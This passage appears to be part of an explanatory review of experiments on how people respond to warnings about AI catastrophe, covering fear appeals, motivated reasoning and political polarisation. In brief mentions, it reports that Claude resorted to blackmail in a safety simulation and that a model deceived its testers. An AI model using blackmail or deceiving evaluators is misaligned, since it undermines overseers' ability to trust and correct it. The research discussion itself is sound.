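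The participants were Americans with no background in computer science. They answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. That left 815 people, 97 of whom had read the doomsday packet. The other four groups read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

| Opinion (five-point scale) | Doomsday readers, before | Doomsday readers, after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
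|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing can prevent harm and errors | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The doomsday readers' answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had some effect than if it had none. The factor for safety testing was 37, also strong evidence. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the subject closest to the AI apocalypse narrative.

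These tests compared the 97 doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. This seriously weakens the result on loss of control, because the statements changed between the two surveys. Participants first judged mild claims, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI, and later judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Agreement would probably have fallen even if nobody had read anything, and it fell in every group.

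Measured concern about losing control fell least among the doomsday readers, so the packet may have raised their concern while the harder questions hid the increase. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference between groups. The gap was largest between the doomsday readers and the people who had read about recommendation systems, but a text about film suggestions may have made loss of control seem far-fetched. The gaps with the readers of the two texts on language models were only 0.15 and 0.27 points, and chance could explain at least the smaller one.

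The result for society is better supported, because participants answered the same question both times and the neutral groups' answers moved slightly the other way. However, the packet barely changed participants' overall expectations about AI replacing human workers or their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm.

The wording experiment gave a clearer result. Some readers read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. In a single session, the content of the articles mattered far more than this difference in wording, although critics have long suspected that human-like language leads the public to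 overestimate AI.

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna asked readers directly how great they thought the risk of extinction was after a full article. Neither of the experiments above did this. The 1,200 American participants read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

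The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The share of people who rated the risk "extremely high", the top of a 7-point scale, was 2 percent in the control group and still only 9 percent among readers of the frightening article. Those readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low".

Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others. In Johanna's analysis, the fear it caused raised ratings, but its lower credibility reduced them. So readers did not simply accept whatever alarmed them. This is a problem for campaigners, because a more frightening text can lose some of its effect by seeming less trustworthy.

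In a much smaller pilot study, Noah C. Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The figure does not measure how likely they thought a catastrophe was before or after reading the article.

### Hope, regulation and a pause

Witte's model predicts that people will support action more readily if they think it can work. Johanna's experiment offers some evidence for this. Participants said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Each group that read one of the three articles supported the agency more than the control group did. Support was highest in the group that read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance.

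Hope about AI apparently did not explain why the hopeful article increased support for regulation. Its readers thought regulation would be more effective, and they found the article more credible. Fear was also associated with greater support for regulation. These findings roughly match Witte's recommendation that a message give people both a reason to worry and a response they can believe in.

The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development, however, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support one. A pause and a regulator would both limit AI companies, but readers may have understood them differently. A regulator is a reason to think that development can continue safely, so news of promising safety work strengthens the case for one. The same news weakens the case for a pause, which makes most sense to someone who thinks nobody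 yet knows how to make development safe.

Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks in the next six months. Johanna did not report whether they did.

The dissertation should be read cautiously, as its author, Johanna, says. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing between statistical methods. The dissertation also used only one article for each emotional tone, so an unusually clear example or a clumsy paragraph in one article could have affected the results. Using several articles for each tone would have made it easier to tell whether the tone was responsible.

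### Newcomers and people who knew the arguments

People who have followed the debate for years may react differently from those who are new to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence from a survey of the audience at a public discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, next questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections that colleagues and AI safety researchers had suggested. The audience then asked questions.

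Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the surveys taken before and after the event.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, but a median can move up a whole 20-point band when only a few people change their answers. The average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

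| Prior familiarity with the arguments | Attendees | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. Initial estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, so lower starting points alone do not explain why newcomers moved further. The figure for experts represents only two people who lowered their answers, and attendees rated their own expertise.

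The people in the hall were not typical of the public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book with a title about everyone dying, and 93 percent of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Self-selection does not explain why their estimates rose during the event, but it limits whom the result applies to, because people who would never attend such a talk might have been harder to persuade.

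Other features of the survey could have exaggerated the rise. Forty people answered only the first survey. If unimpressed attendees were more likely to leave or ignore the second, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk.

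Soares also had an interest in the outcome, since he is president of MIRI, co-wrote the book and the study, and gave the talk. Kestin and Soares openly describe most of the survey's limits, and the figures are plausible, but they sometimes interpret the results generously. Attendees whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs on the basis of the discussion, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could also make an audience more confident.

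### Separating fear from information

The frightening messages in all of these experiments also contained information. People who read the doomsday message learned that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a simulation, which is a sensible reason to doubt that developers can control how their systems behave. They also learned that Hinton, who helped invent the technology, was worried about it. A calm reader might have lowered their opinion of safety testing for the same reasons.

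Johanna's articles have the same problem in reverse. The hopeful version included news about efforts to reduce the danger, which gave its readers a reason to rate the risk lower than readers of the frightening version did. To deal with this, Johanna asked participants what they had felt while reading and found that fear accounted for much of the effect on risk ratings. But people usually become afraid of a danger once they are convinced it is real, so the same statistical pattern would appear if the article persuaded them first and the fear followed.

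This problem is common in research on fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that participants in only 71 of their 248 samples had answered questions about how afraid they felt, and researchers mostly used the answers to check that the message was frightening. The messages in those samples did produce much more fear, but that does not establish that the fear changed people's attitudes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the average effect of frightening messages, 0.29, as the effect of fear.

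The Harvard results give some support to the idea that information explains the change in views. Newcomers, who heard many of the arguments for the first time, changed their views most, while people who already knew the arguments changed theirs little. But fear can also wear off with repetition, so people who had spent years reading about extinction may have been harder to frighten.

Researchers could separate fear from information by adapting the method that Hou and colleagues used for human-like language. They would write a calm and an alarming account of the blackmail simulation, using the same facts, and check that the alarming one frightened people more. They could also give everyone the same account and create the fear another way, such as with an unrelated film clip. If the clip raised people's estimates of AI risk, new information about AI could not explain the increase.

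Experiments can also vary the quality of the argument. Frightened readers who still think carefully should find a sound argument for AI catastrophe more convincing than one with an obvious flaw. If fear has replaced their judgement, the flaw should make little difference. Some experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared strong and weak arguments, but the results are inconsistent. In one study by Enny Das and colleagues, a frightening message had a positive effect with strong arguments (0.99) and a negative one with weak arguments (−0.50). In another of their studies, whether the effect was larger with strong or weak arguments depended on how vulnerable the message made people feel. Most of these groups had fewer than 50 members, too few to settle the matter.

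### How long the effect lasts

The reports of the four AI experiments mention no re-surveying of participants days or weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one of their three experiments from the later ones, so the experiments do not follow anyone over time. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* is labelled a follow-up study, but it tested additional articles and videos, again surveying people before and after they saw them.

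The increases may have been temporary. Someone who has just read about extinction has the subject in mind and can easily think of reasons to worry. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially if they answered the same questions half an hour earlier. Hoes and Gilardi reduced the effect of such guessing by comparing different people, but not the effect of having the subject in mind.

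Research on other dangers suggests that some effects last. Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped their samples by the delay between the message and the measurement, and by whether the message mentioned death.

| Delay before measurement | Message mentioned death | Message did not mention death |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| 1 to 14 days | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
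| More than 14 days | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

Each row comes from different studies with different subjects, so the columns do not show how one effect changed over time. But the bottom row is evidence that fear appeals can still make a difference after more than two weeks. This may not carry over to AI. Someone who gets vaccinated the day after a warning stays vaccinated even if the fear soon fades. A reader persuaded that AI is dangerous usually has no comparable action to take, so the effect lasts only if the reader keeps believing it.

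Lasting beliefs may not lead to action either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured actual vaccinations, and the frightening version of its message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus shot.

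Some campaigners have reached a similar conclusion about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because they do not relate to people's own lives. The group, several of whom work for communications organisations, advises talking about more concrete harms. However, the lack of a mass movement is not evidence that the warnings failed to persuade. In Witte's model, people can believe a threat is real and do nothing because they see no response that would work. Changing only the subject of the warnings would not move those people to act.

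## Personal motives for denying or embracing the threat

Someone who hopes that a warning about AI is wrong is more likely to treat the evidence unevenly than to simply decide to disbelieve it. The bias can begin with what they look for, since a search for "why AI won't kill us" turns up plenty of articles, and so does a search for the opposite. People also test unwelcome claims harder, asking whether they have to believe them, whereas they ask whether they can believe the claims they like. A reader who finds a reassuring article after ten minutes may stop there, but would have kept searching if the article had been frightening. Such a reader could judge every article fairly and still end up with a biased collection. A reader who wants their alarm confirmed can make the same mistakes in the other direction.

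In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people want more evidence before accepting bad news than good news. They gave students strips of ordinary paper, which never changed colour, and told them the strips tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The first group waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

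### Why motive is hard to prove

Both sides in the debate over AI accuse each other of motivated reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' reasoning in that debate, records six who think researchers and institutions avoid or deny the danger because it unsettles them, and one who thinks talk of extinction reflects male status anxiety. People who are sure of the answer make such accusations easily because they see disagreement as bias.

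Suppose Anna and Ben each put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent and then hear the head of an AI company warn about it. Anna thinks executives don't frighten their customers without good reason, so she considers such a warning 80 percent likely if the danger is real and 20 percent likely if it isn't. Ben thinks executives issue warnings to make their products sound powerful, so he considers this one equally likely whether or not the danger is real.

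Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Anna's ratio is 4, so her odds become 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31 percent. Ben's ratio is 1, so he stays at 10 percent. They started with the same estimate and heard the same words, and neither wanted a particular answer. They ended 21 points apart only because they disagreed about why executives give warnings.

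Motive could have produced exactly the same numbers. The economist Michael Thaler, in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), describes motivated reasoning by adding one term to Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × evidence ratio × motive factor

Someone with no preference has a motive factor of 1. If Anna shared Ben's low opinion of the warning, so that her evidence ratio was 1, but wanted to believe in the danger strongly enough to have a motive factor of 4, she would still end at 31 percent. If Ben found the warning as convincing as Anna did in the original story, but had a motive factor of one quarter, he would stay at 10 percent. A pollster who recorded their answers before and after the warning could not tell this story from the original.

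*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, at least in one natural model of such beliefs, any person whose wishes affect their beliefs has a possible unbiased counterpart who would reach the same conclusions from every piece of evidence. Comparing how worried and unworried people react to a warning therefore cannot reveal a motive. The fact that an unbiased person might have reasoned as Ben did also does not clear him of bias.

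In a popular kind of experiment, two groups read about studies with identical methods but opposite conclusions. People usually rate the methods higher when they like the conclusion, and researchers have often taken this as proof of motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the design often cannot support that inference. Someone with good reason to think people can always switch an AI off also has good reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds otherwise, much as a physicist would suspect a mistake in a report of perpetual motion.

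### Experiments that can detect it

Thaler's solution was to ask people to judge whether a source was truthful from messages that gave no evidence either way. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and they estimated the chance that the source was the truthful one. Since they thought either error equally likely, both sources were equally likely to send either message, and an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source. If people trust the source more when the message is welcome, their wishes are the likely reason. About 1,000 Americans answered questions on politically charged topics, and they thought news that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true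 than news that did not.

Another approach is to fix how reliable the evidence is. In *Bayesian or biased?*, researchers gave participants signals that were informative but sometimes wrong, then compared their later beliefs with those that Bayes' rule would give. If Anna and Ben both knew that a source was right 80 percent of the time, they could no longer reasonably disagree about how far to trust it. Researchers can also create the motive themselves by randomly assigning participants a reason to want a particular answer. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that only this last method can establish whether motivated reasoning shapes political beliefs, and that earlier studies had not done this cleanly.

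No published experiment appears to have used any of these designs to study belief in AI catastrophe. Thaler's method needs a question with a known answer, and whether AI will kill everyone is not yet known. Researchers could instead ask about a related fact, such as the share of AI specialists in some survey who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Until they do, the case for every personal motive discussed here, whether for denial or for belief, rests on research into other subjects. The closest evidence is a German experiment on how people interpret data about AI's performance in everyday tasks.

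### Does a horrible prospect cause denial?

The simplest theory of denial is that people reject the idea of extinction because it is horrible. Thaler tested a general version of this in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) and found that wanting the world to be a better place was not enough to distort people's judgement. More than 1,500 people answered questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years, a number almost everyone would presumably like to be high. Participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Many of the same people were biased when the news concerned their party (5.3 points) or their own performance in the experiment (8.5 points).

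The sick children were strangers, but an AI catastrophe would also kill the reader. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on threats to the participants themselves. In the first, people saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, and the direction linked to the shock changed during the experiment. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they earned more for correct ones, so they had good practical reason to report what they saw. Later experiments used other patterns and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

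In the first four experiments, 1,114 participants correctly identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns but only 69.8 percent of the threatening ones, so they tended to see what they hoped to see. In the shock experiment, this bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 to 3 points for the others. In a fifth experiment, the bias disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it, and they became slightly pessimistic. This suggests that anxiety caused the bias. Different starting beliefs cannot explain it, because the researchers chose at random which pattern was threatening.

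Engelmann and colleagues had written down a model of how large the bias should be:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how much anxiety matters to the person, q is the chance that a threatening pattern brings a shock, and Z is how bad the shock is. M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which rises as the evidence becomes clearer. Under this formula, extinction seems especially likely to prompt denial, because the outcome could hardly be worse, the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody pays ordinary people for accurate forecasts about it.

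But the experiments supported only part of the model. Clearer evidence did reduce wishful thinking. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but not reliably more biased, so the prospect of extinction does not necessarily cause more denial just because it is worse. Larger rewards for accuracy helped only in a task where more effort let people see the pattern better. A shock due within eight seconds is also very different from a disaster that may be decades away, which many people can avoid thinking about without denying it.

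### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public avoids messages about extinction because they are reminders of death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing whatever disturbed them. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore attract readers' attention and then make them defensive. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. These last two obstacles are not motives, since they could mislead even someone who sincerely wanted the truth.

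The group tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

This shows that the extinction messages were less effective than the others, but not that they were ineffective, because one theme has to come last in a forced choice. The survey was also designed to find out which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition, rather than which ones they believed.

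The results do not fit the idea that people avoid reminders of death particularly well either. In focus groups, people who cared about the children's theme kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" far outnumbered those for "AI extinction" in August 2025. If people avoided reminders of death, they should have avoided the subject of a child's suicide too. The pattern makes more sense if people care about dangers they can connect with their own families, as Trippenbach and colleagues also argue. Tannenbaum and colleagues' review is further evidence against avoidance, since it found that health messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on average.

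A multi-laboratory project failed to replicate one of the classic findings of terror management theory, that people who have just thought about their own death defend their country more strongly against a critic. Supporters of the theory dispute how much that failure means. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the theory is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

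The rise in estimates that Kestin and Soares recorded at Harvard is only weak evidence against avoidance, because anyone who avoids thinking about extinction would not have attended that evening.

Trippenbach and colleagues all work in advocacy, policy or communication: two at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend the kind of campaigns that such organisations run. They also regard the danger of extinction as real, which may make it easier for them to attribute indifference to psychology than to weaknesses in the argument. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". Readers who had calmly considered the argument and found it weak would also have ranked the messages about extinction last, and the survey could not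 have distinguished them from people who were unable to engage with it.

### Optimism about one's own future

Psychologists have long believed that people think bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves. In Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves less likely to suffer the bad events and more likely to enjoy the good ones. This looks like wishful thinking, since people cannot all have a below-average risk.

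Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias could produce the same pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain the problem with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in Britain get. Suppose everyone knew their own future and compared their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6 percent who will get the disease choose +3. The other 94 percent know they are somewhat safer than average and choose −1. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which researchers would have read as optimism, although everyone told the truth. The people who will get the disease can't choose a number high enough to balance the rest, because the scale stops at +3.

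Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that avoided or corrected for this problem and found no optimism in any of them. In one, 200 people on a London campus estimated the chance of drawing a red counter at least once in four draws from a bag of six. Some were told that a red counter would cost either them or somebody else £5, and their estimates were no lower when the money was their own. Estimates averaged 45.7 percent when money was at stake and 37.2 percent when it was not, as if people thought the outcome likelier because it was bad, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with better controls. These participants estimated odds from a clear description, whereas Engelmann and colleagues' participants had to interpret a blurry image, which may be why only the latter were wishful.

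This kind of optimism could not explain disbelief in extinction, because nobody can think they are less likely than average to die in an event that kills everyone. It could matter for harms that affect only some people, as when smokers think that other smokers will get cancer. Among the immediate harms of AI, someone may expect it to take other people's jobs but not their own.

### Unwelcome remedies and financial stakes

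People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had Americans read a prediction about rising temperatures, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the prediction when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed. In another of their studies, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the effect is not limited to conservatives.

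The experiment nearly isolates the effect of motive, because the prediction stayed the same while the remedy changed. But readers may also have inferred the writer's politics from the remedy. A Republican who reads a call for regulation may guess that a political opponent wrote the text and trust its science less, just as Ben distrusted the executive.

If solution aversion applies to AI, someone hoping for AI-designed medicines should find a warning less believable when it ends with a demand to halt development than when the same warning ends with a request for more safety research. Researchers could easily test this by attaching different remedies to one text and asking readers how likely they think catastrophe is. Johanna's articles varied in how hopeful they were, but the experiment did not compare remedies that readers liked with remedies they disliked.

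A financial stake could work in a similar way. An investor in AI companies, or someone whose salary depends on them, would lose money if governments acted on the danger. Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues show that the threat of losing even small sums can bias what people see. In surveys by the Seismic Foundation in five countries, richer people were also more optimistic about AI. But richer people differ from poorer ones in many ways besides owning shares, and the surveys did not isolate the effect of having a stake in AI.

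Among people who work in AI, it is hard to separate the effect of a personal stake on their views from the effect of what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on how well they knew certain ideas from safety research, including "scalable oversight", the attempt to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly. Of those who knew the term, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of those who knew it less well. Some sceptics may therefore doubt the threat because they have not met the arguments, rather than because of a personal motive. They may also have found the whole subject silly and so never learned its vocabulary.

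People can also have a personal stake in raising alarm. A company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is powerful, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large companies. Staff at safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. These incentives don't show that any of these people are insincere, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning.

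### How liking or disliking AI affects the reading of data

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested whether Germans misread figures about AI that contradict their attitudes. Participants saw a table and had to say which of two options performed better. In one version, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how human clerks had handled their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with an automated AI service. The AI has the better satisfaction rate, 83 percent against 78 percent, but someone who compares only the largest numbers will wrongly choose the clerks because they have more satisfied customers.

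Other participants saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so that the humans did better. A comparison group saw them under neutral names such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". If people who like AI were simply better at arithmetic, they would also do better with the neutral labels. Other tables compared self-driving cars with ordinary ones, and AI with psychiatrists at predicting which prisoners would reoffend. Hemesath and Tepe had measured everyone's attitudes to AI and support for stricter regulation beforehand. Participants learned at the end that the figures were invented.

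| Task | Participants | Correct answers overall | Data that strongly fitted a person's attitude to AI | Data that strongly contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 1,692 | 52% | About 20 points more likely to be right | Over 20 points less likely to be right |
| Self-driving cars | 2,464 | 66% | More likely, by a similar amount | Less likely, by a similar amount |
| Predicting reoffending | The same 2,464 | 61% | No clear difference | Less likely, by a similar amount |

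The differences are measured against the neutral tables, where attitudes to AI had no effect. People who liked AI tended to miss that the humans had done better, and people who disliked it tended to miss that the AI had. A fourth task, on detecting tumours, was dropped because of a labelling error.

This is good evidence that attitudes to AI affect how people read data about it, but it is less clear that wishes are responsible. Guessing between two answers would be right 50 percent of the time, so the 52 percent for parking permits suggests that many participants could not work out the rates. Someone who cannot do the sum will sensibly choose the answer they expected, which requires a prior belief but no wish. The attitude questionnaire cannot separate wishes from prior beliefs, because it covers both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and beliefs, such as thinking that it makes errors.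 Hemesath and Tepe also note that people may have doubted the source of the figures, in which case giving the figures less weight would be closer to ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They suggest varying the source to test this.

The experiment was about permits, cars and prisoners, and each of its tables had a correct answer. Evidence about AI catastrophe is far more ambiguous, which should leave more room for bias if Engelmann and colleagues are right. When a report says that a model deceived its testers, an enthusiast may dismiss it as a laboratory curiosity, while someone who hates AI may read it as a sign of coming catastrophe. The German result makes this a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

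### Reasons to welcome the warning

People who dislike AI companies have a motive for believing that those companies endanger everyone, because the belief gives their dislike a moral justification. But distrust can also be a sound reason for worry, since an accident is more likely if the people in charge are careless or dishonest. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a correlation between distrust and expectations of disaster whether people are indulging a dislike, drawing a sensible inference or doing both.

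Belief in catastrophe may also make people feel that they understand something important that others have missed. The best evidence for such a motive comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2017 Anthony Lantian and colleagues reported that people believed these theories slightly more after an exercise that strengthened their wish to be unique. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the argument for AI catastrophe doesn't depend on a secret plot and some of the most cited scientists in the field endorse it. Most Americans also now tell pollsters they are worried, so a person who wants to stand out might do so more easily by denying the danger.

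Arguing for a position can make people believe it. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues studied debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, and found that debaters' opinions moved towards the side they had to defend. Someone who spends years campaigning against AI, or promoting it, may persuade themselves in the same way.

Solution aversion can also work in reverse. A person who already wants to break up technology companies, or to slow automation to protect jobs, gains a powerful new argument if AI might kill everyone. The German experiment is a limited test of whether policy preferences have this kind of influence. Support for stricter regulation had no clear effect on how people read the data on parking, and at most a slight effect on how they read the data on cars. For reoffending, people whose views on regulation conflicted with the data were up to 15 points less likely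 to read them correctly. But Hemesath and Tepe had to measure support for regulation with a single question, because answers to their planned set of questions hardly correlated with one another. When they used a different question, about whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effect was considerably stronger.

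## Political identity and trust in the messenger

Someone who owns no shares in an AI company and has a secure job may still prefer one answer about AI catastrophe because their friends, family and political allies believe it. This is identity-protective reasoning, a form of motivated reasoning that aims to keep a person in line with their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explained in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* how such reasoning can make sense for each person and still harm everyone.

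One voter's opinion about global warming has practically no effect on the climate, so the voter isn't harmed by getting the science wrong. But if the people around them treat the other side's opinion as disloyal, they could lose friends, standing and perhaps work by voicing it. They are better off reading the evidence the way their group does. When millions of people do this, a country cannot agree on facts that affect all of them. The same applies to extinction from AI, since hardly anyone's private opinion changes the risk.

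Kahan and colleagues thought that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide along political lines, for example, over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phone radiation is harmful. A gap between liberals and conservatives on AI can therefore show identity-protective reasoning only if people also see a particular view of AI as a sign of which side someone is on.

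### Are numerate people more polarised?

Kahan and colleagues predicted that people who are good with numbers would disagree about risks more than other people do. Numerate people are better able to interpret difficult data correctly, but in this theory they make the effort mainly when the easy interpretation is unwelcome. If people disagreed because they misunderstood the evidence, numerate people should disagree less.

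In a 2013 study, 1,111 American adults interpreted a table, a task much like the one Hemesath and Tepe later used for AI in Germany. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, although the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants to vary whether the data favoured the ban.

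Fifty-nine percent of participants gave the wrong answer. Numerate people did better on the skin cream question whatever their politics, but on the gun ban question, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so it could have been quite small.

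Later studies have mostly failed to find it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. In a 2017 email on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Kahan argued that one of the failed replications differed too much from the original study in its size and in its participants' range of numeracy and ideology.

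Stagnaro and colleagues designed their test to meet that kind of objection. They used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, and one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. Each participant read a table on one of five topics: guns, health care, immigration, policing or taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This bias was no larger among numerate people. On gun control it seemed smaller among them, though that could have been chance.

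*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) also found no sign, among 1,000 adults, that numeracy increased bias in favour of a person's political side. Numeracy did seem to increase bias in favour of their existing views on gun control. But only half of the answers were correct, the same as would be expected from guessing, and Stagnaro and colleagues found no such pattern for existing beliefs.

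The idea that clever partisans are the most biased is therefore weakly supported, but the largest of these tests still found ordinary political bias. The bias shrank only slightly, to 8.1 points, when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's existing beliefs about the topic. That makes loyalty a more plausible cause, although a questionnaire is unlikely to capture everything a person believes about gun control.

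### How the American split developed

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, YouGov found a gap of 17 points, all of it due to increased worry among liberals. Other polls give a rough idea of when the two sides diverged, including a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey described in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

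| Poll | Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
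| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

The Pew result was a change, because Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The two sides probably separated after mid-2025, and at least partly before the September 2026 warnings. But only the surveys in the first and fourth rows use the same question, and "liberal" and "Democrat" do not describe the same people.

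Travis M.'s *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI, from job losses to superintelligence. Political views did not predict a person's average level of concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but politics had no notable link with the other 14 concerns.

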